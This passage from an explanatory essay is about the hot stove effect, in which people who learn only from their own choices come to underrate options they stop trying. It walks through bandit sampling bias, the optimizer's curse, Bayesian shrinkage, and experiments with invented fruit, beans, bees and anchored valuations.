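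If she could see what she would have got from the options she passed over, she would correct underestimates without any trial. But missing feedback may not be the only reason people are slow to notice improvements. In the experiments of *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people picked the better option less often when they had to notice an improvement than when they had to notice a decline. The gap was 23 percentage points when they saw only the payoffs of their own choices, and still 12 points when they also saw the other payoffs.

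Language model training can have the same gap in feedback. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers scores only the answers that the model produces. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), this training mainly reinforces answers that were already likely. If the model rarely produces the correct solution to a problem, training can strengthen its most probable wrong answer instead.

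Uninformative feedback corrects neither overestimates nor underestimates, as when a donor never finds out what a charity achieved. The value of the safe option also matters. If bread were worth 50, the shopper would have reason to try both fruits. If it were worth 90, she would probably try neither, so her errors would still average zero. They would also do her no harm, since she would be right to eat bread.

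The example also treats the fruits as unrelated. If the shopper thinks her errors about them are likely to be similar, she can learn about one by eating the other, but this can make her estimate worse. She expected 85 from the fruit she ate and got 70. If she lowers her estimate of the untried fruit by half that difference, it falls from 55 to 47.5, further from the truth. She would do better to reason that fruits of this sort are worth about 70 and raise her estimate. Rich and Gureckis, in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, describe a related trap for people who attend to only some of an option's features. For example, someone who decides that red berries are sour may avoid them all and never learn that leaf shape is a better predictor of taste.

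### Bad luck that lasts

When payoffs are noisy, a learner can start with an accurate estimate and come to underrate an option through bad luck. Suppose a bet pays 1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true mean is 0, and declining always pays 0. The learner takes the bet once, then quits if she loses and takes it once more if she wins. Her estimate is the average of the payoffs she has seen.

| Payoffs seen | Probability | Estimate |
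|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1, then −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, then 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

The average estimate is −0.25. If she could carry on until her first loss, however long that took, it would be about −0.39.

The bets are fair, so pooling the results of the roughly 1,500 bets made by a thousand such learners would give an average payoff near zero. But each learner has only her own results. A learner who loses her first bet stops with that loss as her entire record, while one who wins keeps betting, and her later results tend to bring her average back toward zero.

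Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the error. If $N$ is the number of times the learner tries an option, $\mu$ its true mean and $\hat\mu$ the average payoff she has seen from it, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu - \mu] = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

The bias is negative whenever the average and the number of trials are positively correlated. In the example, their covariance is 0.375 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, so the bias is again −0.375/1.5 = −0.25.

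The result can also hold for learners that don't quit after a single loss. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that after any fixed number of rounds, the expected average payoff seen from each option is no higher than its true mean, provided the learner's rule for choosing options meets two conditions. First, if the learner picks an option, it would also have picked it with a higher average from the same number of trials, other things being equal. Second, when the learner passes over an option, that option's past payoffs don't affect which other option it picks. The expected average equals the true mean only if the option's own payoffs don't affect how often the learner tries it.

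A greedy learner meets both conditions. So do several methods that explore, including some that occasionally choose at random or favour options with few trials. Exploration reduces the harm from this bias but does not remove it. Nie and colleagues simulated two options with true means of 1 and 0.75 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The greedy rule's bias was −0.29 after eight rounds and still about −0.2 after a thousand. In their simulations, a rule that favours less-tried options kept returning to the best option, so the bias for that option soon faded. In another simulation with five options, the greedy rule underestimated at least three of them in about two thirds of the runs.

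An analyst can correct much of this bias afterwards. Nie and colleagues add some randomness to the choices of the rule that produces the data, then account for that rule in their estimates. But this correction can't supply the payoffs of trials that the learner never made.

### Trying less without giving up

Few people avoid a disappointing option altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the downward bias remains even if a bad start only makes the learner try an option less often. In his example, a firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when it runs short.

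In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two observations, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average 1, the expected overall average falls to 2/12, or about 0.17, after the ten further observations. If they average −1, it rises only to −2/3 after the one further observation. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad ones affect the final average more, so its expected value is −0.14. About 59 per cent of learners end with an average below zero.

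Denrell proves the same for any payoff distribution with a finite mean, provided that a higher early average always leads to more observations. The result also holds for learners who give recent payoffs more weight. The bias reverses if bad results lead to more observations, as with an inspector who retests only the machines that fail. The learner's errors eventually fade because she keeps taking observations, but they can be permanent if she stops completely.

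### How this differs from risk aversion

Half the learners in the example refuse a fair bet after one try because they believe it loses money. This can look like risk aversion, but the learners don't mind the spread of outcomes. A risk-averse person dislikes the spread, and can refuse the bet even when she knows it averages zero. A long record of the bet's payoffs would change the learners' minds but not hers.

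Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) proves that a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain option with the same mean and a symmetric distribution, even if she follows the best possible learning policy. He also shows that the preference can reverse when the uncertain option usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot. Suppose a bet pays 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, so its mean is 0. If learners make at most two trials and quit after a loss, 81 per cent of them see only wins and rate the bet at 1. The average estimate is still negative, at −0.45, because the few who lost rate the bet so low. Most of these learners would choose the risky option, and they might seem reckless to an observer.

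The evidence on people is mixed. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, describes studies in which the effect can explain risk aversion and mistrust of others. But *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, by Biele, Erev and Ert, reports two experiments in which the options' payoffs changed over time and the typical participant did not become risk averse.

New options raise a similar puzzle. Denrell and March say that learning is biased against them, while *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* concludes that most people rate a new option above an older one with the same payoff distribution. The two claims are compatible if they concern different kinds of novelty. In the fair-bet example, a newcomer who correctly values the bet at 0 rates it higher than half of the people who have tried it do, and lower than only a quarter of them do. Learning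 can be biased against an activity that takes practice, such as playing the violin, because a learner who judges it by her first attempts, which go worse than later ones, may give it up too soon.

### A learner with honest estimates

Much of this pessimism comes from how the learner forms her estimates. The shopper estimated the value of two fruits at 85 and 55 when both were worth 70. If fruits of this kind are generally worth about 70 and her guesses tend to be 15 too high or too low, then with a calibrated prior she would estimate both at close to 70 and try both.

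In general, a learner who starts with a calibrated prior and updates correctly has a mean error of zero, even over options that she never tries. Denrell proves this by noting that a correct estimate already takes account of everything the learner knows, so she can't predict whether the next observation will raise or lower it. This holds whatever rule she uses to decide how many observations to take. Her final estimates therefore have the same average as her initial ones, and a calibrated prior gets that average right.

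The hundred shoppers in the previous section who refused an unfamiliar fruit each estimated its value at 48. About eighty of the fruits are worth 40, so those estimates are 8 too high, and about twenty are worth 80, so those are 32 too low. The errors sum to zero (80 × 8 − 20 × 32 = 0), but only the twenty shoppers whose estimates are too low lose anything by their error.

An error changes the learner's choice between an option and bread only if her estimate and the true value lie on opposite sides of bread's value. If she overrates a fruit in this way, she buys it and discovers her mistake, but if she underrates it, she may eat bread for the rest of her life. This part of the hot stove effect occurs even when she is perfectly calibrated. The errors that keep leading her to worse choices are all underestimates, even when her errors average zero.

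Delaney and colleagues expected the remaining errors to tend towards pessimism. For the average error to be negative, the learner must be making another mistake, such as taking her first guesses at face value, using raw averages of payoffs, or starting from a prior that is too low on average. Priors can also be wrong in different directions for different people. If one diner expects too much of celeriac and another too little, the optimist will taste it and correct her estimate, while the pessimist won't. Even if their errors cancelled out at first, their average estimate will then be too low.

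Le Mens and Denrell (2011) argue in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* that patterns of error can arise even in people who process information perfectly and know how their sample came about. They attribute these patterns to "interested" search, in which people care about the payoffs of their trials as well as the information they gain.

To see how, suppose half of all new acquaintances are good company. A meeting with one of them is pleasant, worth 1, three times in four and otherwise unpleasant, worth −1. The other half have the reverse odds. Someone with a calibrated prior has time to meet each acquaintance at most twice, and her estimate of the first meeting is 0. If it goes badly, she correctly estimates the second at −0.25 and is right to spend the time alone instead. If it goes well, she estimates the second at 0.25 and goes. A second good meeting raises her estimate to 0.4,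 and a bad one returns it to 0. Her final estimates average exactly zero, but she ends with an unfavourable opinion of 50 per cent of acquaintances and a favourable one of only 31 per cent.

Now suppose she works with some of them and will meet them a second time whatever she thinks of them. She ends up with an unfavourable opinion of only 31 per cent of these colleagues, and she likes the same share. Le Mens and Denrell offer such differences in access as a rational explanation for why people prefer their own group and popular options. The average opinion of both groups is zero in these cases, so the effect comes from how often opinions are unfavourable.

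Denrell proves a similar result for learners with normal priors and payoffs. If better early results lead to more observations, most learners end up with estimates below the prior mean, although the average estimate stays equal to it. In his example with two initial observations, 53 per cent of calibrated learners finish below zero if the noise variance equals the prior variance, and 58 per cent if it is five times as large. The average doesn't fall because the low estimates rest on fewer observations and are therefore less extreme than the high ones.

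Calibration also applies to the options as a whole, so any one of them can still be underrated on average. In the example, people who are good company have a true value of 0.5, but she ends up rating them at about 0.16 on average.

### Disappointment with the option that looked best

The learner also tends to overrate the options she chooses. If several guesses contain random errors, the highest is likely to be one that is too high, so the option that looks best tends to disappoint. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), Smith and Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The shopper overrated her favourite fruit by 15 when she bought it. She discovered this error by trying the fruit, whereas the hot stove effect concerns errors about fruits she leaves alone.

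*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the curse from Jensen's inequality. If $\hat v_i$ is an unbiased guess of the value of option $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat v_i\right] \ge \max_i \mathbb{E}[\hat v_i].$$

The same reasoning showed that information about a good can't have negative value. In that case the shopper could gain from a spread of possible true values, but here the spread is only error. With ten equally good options and guesses whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest guess is on average 1.54 too high.

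Something similar happens at auctions, where bidders make different guesses about the value of the same object. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, in which the average winning bid was \$10.01. This overpayment is called the *winner's curse*, and it tends to grow with the number of bidders.

The two biases can appear together after only three trials. Suppose a learner tries two fair bets once each, where each bet pays 1 or −1, and then retries the one that did better, choosing the left one if they tie. On average, the learner's mean observed payoff is −0.125 for each bet, but the higher of the two means is +0.375. Either bet can come out ahead, so each can be underrated on average while whichever is ahead is overrated.

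Shin and colleagues therefore object that the title of Nie and colleagues' paper could mislead people who use such data. The negative bias applies when the option and the number of rounds are both fixed in advance. Stopping at a favourable moment pushes the average up, and so does picking the option with the best record. A learner who took the fair bet until her first win and then stopped would, on average, rate it at about 0.39. Shin and colleagues also prove that one widely used method for finding the best option overestimates, on average, the value of the option it reports.

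### What better estimates do to discovery

Adjusting the guesses removes both the disappointment and the average pessimism. Suppose the true values of a thousand unfamiliar goods are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a greedy shopper's guesses have errors with a standard deviation of 10. Bread is worth 65, and one trial reveals a good's value. The correct adjustment moves each guess halfway towards 60, so a guess of 80 becomes an estimate of 70.

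| | Guesses at face value | Adjusted guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goods tried | 362 | 240 |
| Their average estimate before the trial | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Their average true value | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| Goods tried that are worse than bread | 142 | 72 |
| Average error on untried goods | −4.2 | 0 |
| Untried goods that are better than bread | 89 | 141 |

When the shopper takes her guesses at face value, she overrates the goods she tries by an average of 7.3 and underrates the rest by an average of 4.2. Adjusting the guesses brings both averages to zero and halves her bad purchases. It also leaves her with 141 undiscovered favourites instead of 89, because her exaggerated guesses had led her to try more goods. So a learner's average pessimism is a poor guide to how much she is missing. With adjusted guesses, the shopper always makes the best choice for tonight, but to find more of the 141 favourites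 she would have to plan ahead and try some goods that look worse than bread.

How well the adjustment works in practice depends on how accurate the prior is. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) studies online experiments in which a company uses the same data to choose changes to its product and to measure how well they work. It warns that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, and presents one designed to depend on it less. If the shopper moved her guesses towards 50 when the goods really average 60, she would bring the pessimism back.

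A calibrated shopper also tries fewer goods when she is a poor judge of them. If the errors in her guesses had a standard deviation of 20, she would have to move each guess most of the way towards 60. Only about 132 of the thousand estimates would then exceed bread's 65, although about 309 of the goods are better than bread.

Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, show how this can build on itself. In their model, a decision-maker who reasons correctly and plans ahead judges a new opportunity each period from a noisy signal. The opportunities are unrelated in quality, but each acceptance helps her judge the next one more accurately, while a rejection returns her accuracy to its starting level. For example, an employer who keeps a new recruit can compare the next one with someone whose work she knows.

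If accepting an average opportunity would leave her worse off now, earlier acceptances make further ones more likely, because she would lose the information she has built up by rejecting, and a more accurate signal more often raises her estimate above a demanding standard. If the average opportunity is attractive enough, the effect can reverse, because better information then gives her more reasons to reject. Meyer and Zwiebel compare this with a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch, in which employers can judge applicants from their own group more accurately. When the standard is demanding, employers hire more applicants from their own group, even though they have no preference for it and know that both groups are equally able.

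## Experiments on people learning what they like

People rarely work out the value of information when choosing what to eat, so they may try more or fewer new things than the shopper in the theory would. To find out, Delaney and colleagues turned their model into an online game with bread as the safe option and ten invented fruits. They assigned each player a fixed value for every fruit, so they could compare what she chose with what she would have chosen if she had known her tastes.

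### A shop with invented fruit

Each player had 10 or 20 rounds and an income of 3 or 6 per round. Every item cost 1, and bread was always worth 65 points. For each player, the program set each fruit's value to a random whole number between 50 and 80. At first it showed her only a guess, which was the true value plus a random error of up to 25 points either way for some players and up to 49 for others. She saw a fruit's true value once she had bought a whole unit of it. Half the fruits had a 25 per cent chance of being on sale in any round, and the rest had a 50 per cent chance. Each player earned a dollar for every thousand points.

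Delaney and colleagues ran the game in February 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 646 people who finished earned an average of $4.80, plus 50 cents for a questionnaire. Another 606 signed up but did not finish. Nine in ten of them made no choices, probably because the server timed out.

| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Players who tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
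| Players who tried every fruit better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Average error of the values shown to players at the end | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| Points earned in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |

Some players with short lives never had the chance to try all ten fruits. Given the game's odds, about a quarter of players with 10 rounds would be expected never to see every fruit on sale, compared with under 2 per cent of those with 20.

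Players also explored less over time. Of the 299 who had 20 rounds, three quarters tried nothing new in the last five. The theory predicts this, but we would expect it anyway, because a discovery is worth little when the game is about to end. The same people might have kept exploring in a longer game, so the experiment can't show that they would never have learned what they like.

### What made players try a fruit

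Most of the features that should in theory affect whether people try a fruit did so. People were about 11 percentage points more likely to have tried a fruit by any given round if it had a 50 per cent chance of being on sale than if it had a 25 per cent chance. A starting guess ten points higher raised this likelihood by about 7 percentage points when errors were small and 4 when they were large. The higher income raised it by 6.5 percentage points.

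With larger errors, players were up to 15 percentage points more likely to try the fruits with the lowest guesses and up to 15 points less likely to try those with the highest. Delaney and colleagues estimate that the effect changed direction at a guess of about 65, the value of bread, as the theory predicts for a risk-averse shopper.

Players with 20 rounds ahead of them had the most to gain from early discoveries, but they unexpectedly tried fewer of the available goods in the first round than players with 10. They explored faster after that. Delaney and colleagues have no explanation for the slow start.

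### How much players lost

Players also made plain mistakes. In 21 per cent of choices, they bought something they had already tried when something better that they had also tried was on sale. In nearly two thirds of these mistakes, the difference was less than 10 points. Neither curiosity nor dislike of risk can explain the mistakes, since the player knew both values. Players therefore lost points in the last round partly through such mistakes and partly because there were good fruits they had never discovered, and the efficiency figures don't separate the two.

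Those figures should also be compared with what players could earn without learning. Given the odds in the game, the best item on sale was worth about 74 on average, so a player who ate only bread would have earned about 88 per cent of the maximum. A player who picked at random would have earned about the same, because the fruits were worth 65 on average. In their last round, players with 10 rounds got only about a fifth of the possible gain over that baseline, while those with 20 got about 60 per cent.

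Over their whole lives, players with 10 rounds averaged 84.6 per cent, less than they would have earned from bread alone. But they earned nothing in 7 per cent of rounds, probably because they took longer than the one minute allowed for choosing. Excluding those rounds, they averaged about 91 per cent.

The share of players who stopped exploring too soon depends on how a sensible player would interpret the guesses. In their 2018 draft, Delaney and colleagues counted a player as likely to go on losing if she had tried every fruit with a guess above 65 but had missed at least one that was really better than bread. By this count, 35.5 per cent of players with 10 rounds and 32.8 per cent of those with 20 were likely to go on losing. A player who plans ahead would also try some fruits with lower guesses. In their 2019 revision, which came before publication in *Experimental Economics* in 2020,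 Delaney and colleagues added a stricter count, which included only players who had tried those fruits too and still missed one better than bread. This was 12.7 per cent of players with 10 rounds and 12.4 per cent of those with 20.

The stricter count also assumes that the player knows how the program produced the guesses. Suppose errors are at most 25 points and a fruit has a guess of 45. Its true value must lie between 50 and 70, and is 60 on average. A guess from 55 to 75 fits every possible value equally well, so it carries no information, and the fruit is worth 65 on average, the same as bread. About 41 per cent of the guesses with small errors and about 70 per cent of those with large errors were uninformative.

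A player who understood this could have tried any such fruit in place of bread without expecting to lose anything. Yet about a third of players with 20 rounds never tried at least one fruit that was worth at least as much as bread on average. This weakens the experiment as evidence for the theory, in which people leave things untried because they expect to lose more from a trial than they would gain from what it teaches them. Many players may instead have taken their guesses too literally. They knew that each guess was the true value plus or minus a random number, but they would have needed to know the range of true values to correct for that error.

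The measured pessimism has a similar problem. The average error in the guesses for untried fruits started at −0.2 and became more negative because players bought the overrated fruits and saw their true values, which removed those fruits from the untried group. For fruits that players with 20 rounds never tried, the average error was −15.3. Nobody became more pessimistic about any particular untried fruit, because the guess on the screen never changed.

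Delaney and colleagues also calculated these errors from the guesses the program assigned, not from beliefs that players stated. With small errors, a fruit with a guess of 45 counts as an error of −15 on average. But a player who knew the range would expect that fruit to be worth 60, so their average error would be zero, as a calibrated learner's should be.

The game also made learning easier than it is in real life. On average, fewer than four fruits were on sale in a round, so a player with an income of 6 could usually have tried them all. One unit revealed a fruit's exact value, and the program recorded it for her. But the players had only a few dollars at stake and may have explored less carefully than they would for something important.

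Players who bought a fruit read a number off a screen instead of tasting anything, which is closer to learning a price than to finding out whether they like a food. The game is good evidence about which options people try when trying has a cost, but it can't show how well they recognise their own enjoyment.

### Learning which beans to eat

Players in the fruit game got their first impressions from the program, but people in a set of earlier experiments had to form their own. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) begin with oysters, which look slimy to some people but nobody can judge without eating one. They then tested the idea with a computer game about beans.

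The beans varied in shape and number of speckles. Some kinds gave the player 10 units of energy and others took away 10, and each turn used up 1 unit. She saw one bean at a time and learned its effect only if she chose to eat it. No simple rule such as "rounder is better" worked, so she had to learn which combinations of shape and speckling were safe.

In the first experiment, 88 students played a game in which they saw 36 beans three times each, and then sorted the beans into good and bad without feedback. They sorted 77 per cent of the bad beans correctly but only 61 per cent of the good ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. During the game they had learned to avoid bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate hardly changed.

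Missing feedback could explain this gap, but so could a tendency to pay more attention to bad outcomes, which many psychologists had proposed. The second experiment tested these explanations with 208 students. Some saw a bean's effect only if they chose it, while others also saw what each rejected bean would have done. The gap between good and bad beans appeared only in the first group. If people simply learned more from bad outcomes, it should have appeared in both. Whether the instructions talked about winning or losing points made no difference.

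Full feedback did not make people more accurate overall, however. It evened out their mistakes between good and bad beans.

Fazio and colleagues then changed how willing people were to take a chance. In one experiment, 137 students played one of two versions of the game. Good beans were worth 10 and bad ones −2 in the first version, and good beans were worth 2 and bad ones −10 in the second. Students tried 73 per cent of beans in the first version and 63 per cent in the second, and the gap in learning was smaller in the group that tried more. Another experiment had a similar result when students first solved mazes about reaching food or escaping a predator. In both experiments, the number of beans students tried accounted for most or all of the effect on the gap.

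The most direct test gave some students true tips and others false ones. Before playing, 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, saying either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. A second player's note backed it up.

Students who were wrongly told that the beans were good tried them, lost energy, and by the fourth opportunity were avoiding them as much as students who had been correctly warned. Students who were wrongly told that the beans were bad mostly avoided them for the whole game, and at the end judged them much less accurately than any other group did. This is the same pattern as in the example of the optimist and the pessimist with celeriac, except that here the mistaken beliefs came from the experimenters.

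The tip worked only on people who believed it. In an earlier version, with a milder note and no second player to confirm it, the tips had no reliable effect on the group as a whole, but the pattern appeared among the roughly half of participants who followed the advice the first two times.

The bean experiments also showed a pessimism that missing feedback does not explain. Students tended to call an unfamiliar bean bad when it was equally similar to known good and known bad ones. This happened even with full feedback, and it remained after Fazio and colleagues allowed for how well each student had learned the original beans. People seem to give more weight to a resemblance to something bad than to something good, which would make their prior for untried things too low.

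A computer simulation supports treating the two effects separately. In 2003, Eiser, Fazio and others trained a small neural network on the same beans. When it got feedback only on beans it "ate", it identified nearly all the bad beans but only 70 per cent of the good ones. With full feedback it made no errors. It judged new beans no more negatively than its learning of the old ones would predict. The network had no special sensitivity to bad outcomes, so missing feedback alone could produce the gap in learning.

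### Ignoring a feature that matters

In the bean game, a student could reject a good bean because she had confused it with a similar bad one. Rich and Gureckis tested whether people would make a more systematic error if they could sort things by a simple rule that was nearly right.

The 101 participants played beekeepers who chose whether to collect honey from hives. The bees varied in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. Only bees with a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and a striped body, were dangerous, which made 4 of the 16 varieties dangerous. Participants earned 2 cents for collecting from a friendly hive and lost 10 cents if they were stung.

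Suppose a beekeeper notices that six-legged bees sometimes sting and pays no attention to their bodies. Half of the six-legged varieties are dangerous, so approaching one earns her an average of (2 − 10)/2 = −4 cents. She is right to avoid them all, given what she has noticed, but she gives up the honey from four friendly varieties and never sees the spotted, six-legged bees that would show her mistake.

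After 64 trials, people who saw the outcome only when they approached a hive chose correctly 71.5 per cent of the time in a test. Those who also saw the outcome when they avoided a hive scored 81.5 per cent. The first group also followed a one-feature rule more closely, on 83 per cent of test trials compared with 74 per cent for the second. The first group estimated that about 36 per cent of hives were dangerous and the second estimated 28 per cent, though this difference was only marginally significant. The true figure was 25 per cent.

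The two groups did not differ significantly in the points they earned. Some people with full feedback approached nearly everything in the test, and the points they lost to stings offset much of what the others had gained.

In this experiment, unlike in the bean game, full feedback made people more accurate overall, possibly because a bee's legs were easy to count, whereas the beans were so hard to tell apart that people stayed confused even after seeing every outcome. Rich and Gureckis's simulations also suggest that the amount of feedback matters less than which bees it covers. A simulated learner that received as much feedback as the trapped one, but on randomly chosen bees, did not develop the bias.

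*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reports later experiments in which people fell into the same trap, even when the experimenters changed the task in ways they expected to help. Fewer than a quarter of participants with missing feedback learned the full rule, while most of those with full feedback did.

In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) repeated the experiment with 215 adults and 128 learning trials. When most bees were friendly, 39.1 per cent of people with missing feedback used the one-feature rule in the final test. Across the experiment, full feedback roughly quadrupled the odds of using the complete rule rather than the one-feature rule.

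Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that 12 varieties lost people a point and only 4 were friendly, each earning 3 points. Among people with missing feedback, this multiplied the odds of using the complete rule rather than the one-feature rule by about eight. The researchers suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention and explore more.

The hot stove effect is a simpler explanation. When most bees are friendly, people who use a one-feature rule avoid four friendly varieties and never discover these mistakes. When most bees are dangerous, people who use the same kind of rule approach eight varieties and also make four mistakes, but they discover each one by being stung.

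Avoiding losses seems to mislead children less often than adults. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used a task in which people who avoided losses could reach the wrong conclusion. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the task's true structure better. But exploring can bring losses in such a task, so the adults may have learned less without being worse off.

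According to research summarised by Liu and colleagues (2025), giving adults more opportunities to explore doesn't reliably free them from the trap. People in the trap also often fail to notice when the rewards change, which would be a serious handicap for someone whose tastes drift.

All these tasks involve many varieties that resemble one another. The simplest hot stove effect, with a single risky option, has been harder to find. Rich and Gureckis call it surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory, citing Biele, Erev and Ert's experiments among others. One reason may be that people value information. In the bee experiment, participants with missing feedback approached more hives at the start than those with full feedback. People may be curious enough to give a single doubtful option another chance, but they have less reason to test a rule they think they have found.

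### Tastes for real goods

None of these games tested whether people can find out what they enjoy. The effect of a bean or the danger of a bee was the same for every player given the same rules, so an honest tip from another player could replace a trial. Such a tip could not replace trying oysters to find out whether one likes them.

Experiments with real food would test more directly how people learn what they like, but the results would be harder to measure. Delaney and colleagues chose invented fruit partly because people get full and start with different tastes and amounts of experience. Researchers also don't know how much someone would enjoy a real food she has never eaten, so they can only observe whether her choices change.

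The studies of real choices that Delaney and colleagues review give indirect evidence that people learn what they like. People usually demand more money to give up a good than they would pay to get it. Experiments by Coursey and colleagues (1987), Shogren and colleagues (1994) and List (2003) found that such gaps, and similar errors, often shrink as people repeat their choices. People may be discovering how much they value the goods, or merely learning how to trade. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004) found that bids can also converge when experimenters tell people what each good is worth. These bidders had no tastes to discover, so practice at bidding can produce at least some of the improvement.

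Feedback also matters in choices between gambles. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) had people repeat choices like those Allais used. Repetition alone did not make their choices more consistent with expected utility, but repetition with feedback did. This fits Plott's view that people need to experience the results. It is weaker evidence that people learned what they wanted, because they may instead have come to understand the gambles better.

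Studies that follow people over longer periods disagree about how stable their preferences are. Andersen and colleagues (2008) and Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) found some stability, and changes that depended predictably on circumstances. Chuang and Schechter (2015) studied developing countries and found very little stability over several years, except in survey measures of social preferences. They attribute the instability to the experimental measures. Even perfectly stable preferences would not show that people had found what they liked best.

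Armantier and colleagues (2016) studied preference discovery directly, with a theory and a laboratory experiment. They compared explanations of how people experiment and revise their beliefs, but did not ask which options people never try.

A direct test of that would have to override people's choices. Researchers could ask people which of several unfamiliar foods they would refuse, have them taste a random selection regardless of their answers, and count how many of the refused foods they later buy with their own money.

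## Whether there are fixed preferences to discover

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and people later bought many of the foods they had refused. They may have been wrong about their tastes and found out by trying the foods, or eating the foods may have given them new tastes. Only the first explanation fits the theory so far, which treats tastes as fixed.

Plott's discovered preference hypothesis makes the same assumption. Braga and Starmer consider what the hypothesis means for the surveys that governments use to put a money value on public goods. Because these surveys rely on standard preference theory, people's inconsistent answers are a serious problem if they refute the theory and a smaller one if they are only errors. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who edited *The Construction of Preference* (2006), are associated with the opposing view that people often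 construct a preference when asked for it. On that view, the diner may have no value for celeriac until she has to give one, and a different question might have produced a different value.

### Prices from a social security number

The best-known evidence that people construct their preferences comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student said whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then stated the most she would pay for it. Her answers could lead to a real purchase.

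Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of \$56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered \$16. Yet more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. An irrelevant number, or *anchor*, raises or lowers people's valuations in general, but their valuations of different goods remain consistent with one another.

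The students had not tried these products, so they may have had fixed preferences but been guessing at the prices. In the next experiment, 132 people first listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream so that they knew what they were pricing. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and gave the rest no number. Everyone then stated the least they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, three times for each length. On average, people asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents, those asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents, and those given no number wanted 44 cents. All three groups wanted more for longer sounds.

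The anchor may have affected only how people converted annoyance into money. In a version with stakes ten times as high, students with high social security numbers again asked for more than those with low ones, \$5.76 against \$3.55. But the anchor made no significant difference when they ranked the sound among everyday nuisances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, so they seem to have known how annoying it was.

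Money does not fully explain this, however. Another 59 people chose between the sound and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those first asked about one minute of the sound would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those first asked about three minutes.

Later attempts to reproduce these effects found weaker ones. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for simple lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the experiment with the scream and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Anchors may therefore move valuations much less than the original results suggest.

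Even a large anchoring effect need not change which new things people try. In the experiment with the scream, the ratios between people's prices for different lengths were about the same in every group, as if the anchor had multiplied all the prices by the same factor. If an anchor doubled the value the shopper put on both bread and the unfamiliar fruit, she would lose 34 instead of 17 by trying the fruit and gain 6 instead of 3 in each later round. She would still need a discount factor of 0.85. But if an anchor halved the value of the fruit alone, the fruit would be worth 40 or 20 against bread's 65, and she would have no reason to try it. Anchors therefore distort such choices most when the new option and the safe one are different kinds of thing, such as a holiday and a sum of money.

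### Telling discovery from construction

One possible test is whether an irrelevant starting point affects people's valuations less as they gain experience. It should if people are discovering their preferences, whereas both views allow a person's valuations to settle. In the scream experiment, the gap between the groups did not shrink significantly over nine trials.

Ariely and colleagues then had 53 students bid against one another in groups of six to eight, and paid the lowest bidders to hear the sound. The anchor was 10 cents for some groups and a dollar for others. Bids within each group drew closer together over the nine rounds, but the average payment per sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Someone who watched the bids converge in a single group might have concluded that its members were discovering what the sound was worth to them.

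A lack of convergence can't rule out discovery unless everyone has had the relevant experience, which the pessimist about celeriac never gets.

Another test is whether the order of experience matters. A learner with fixed preferences who uses Bayes' rule should reach the same belief from the same evidence in any order. Ariely and colleagues played three different unpleasant noises to 44 students. With each noise, they asked about a hypothetical payment of 10, then 50, then 90 cents for half the students, and in the reverse order for the others. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three amounts, but the students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started at 90 asked for 63. The first amount had more influence than the latest one, although it had come with a different noise.

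Order can matter even when preferences are fixed, because it can change what people try, as with the kumquats and the rhubarb. An experiment on order therefore has to give everyone the same experiences by the end.

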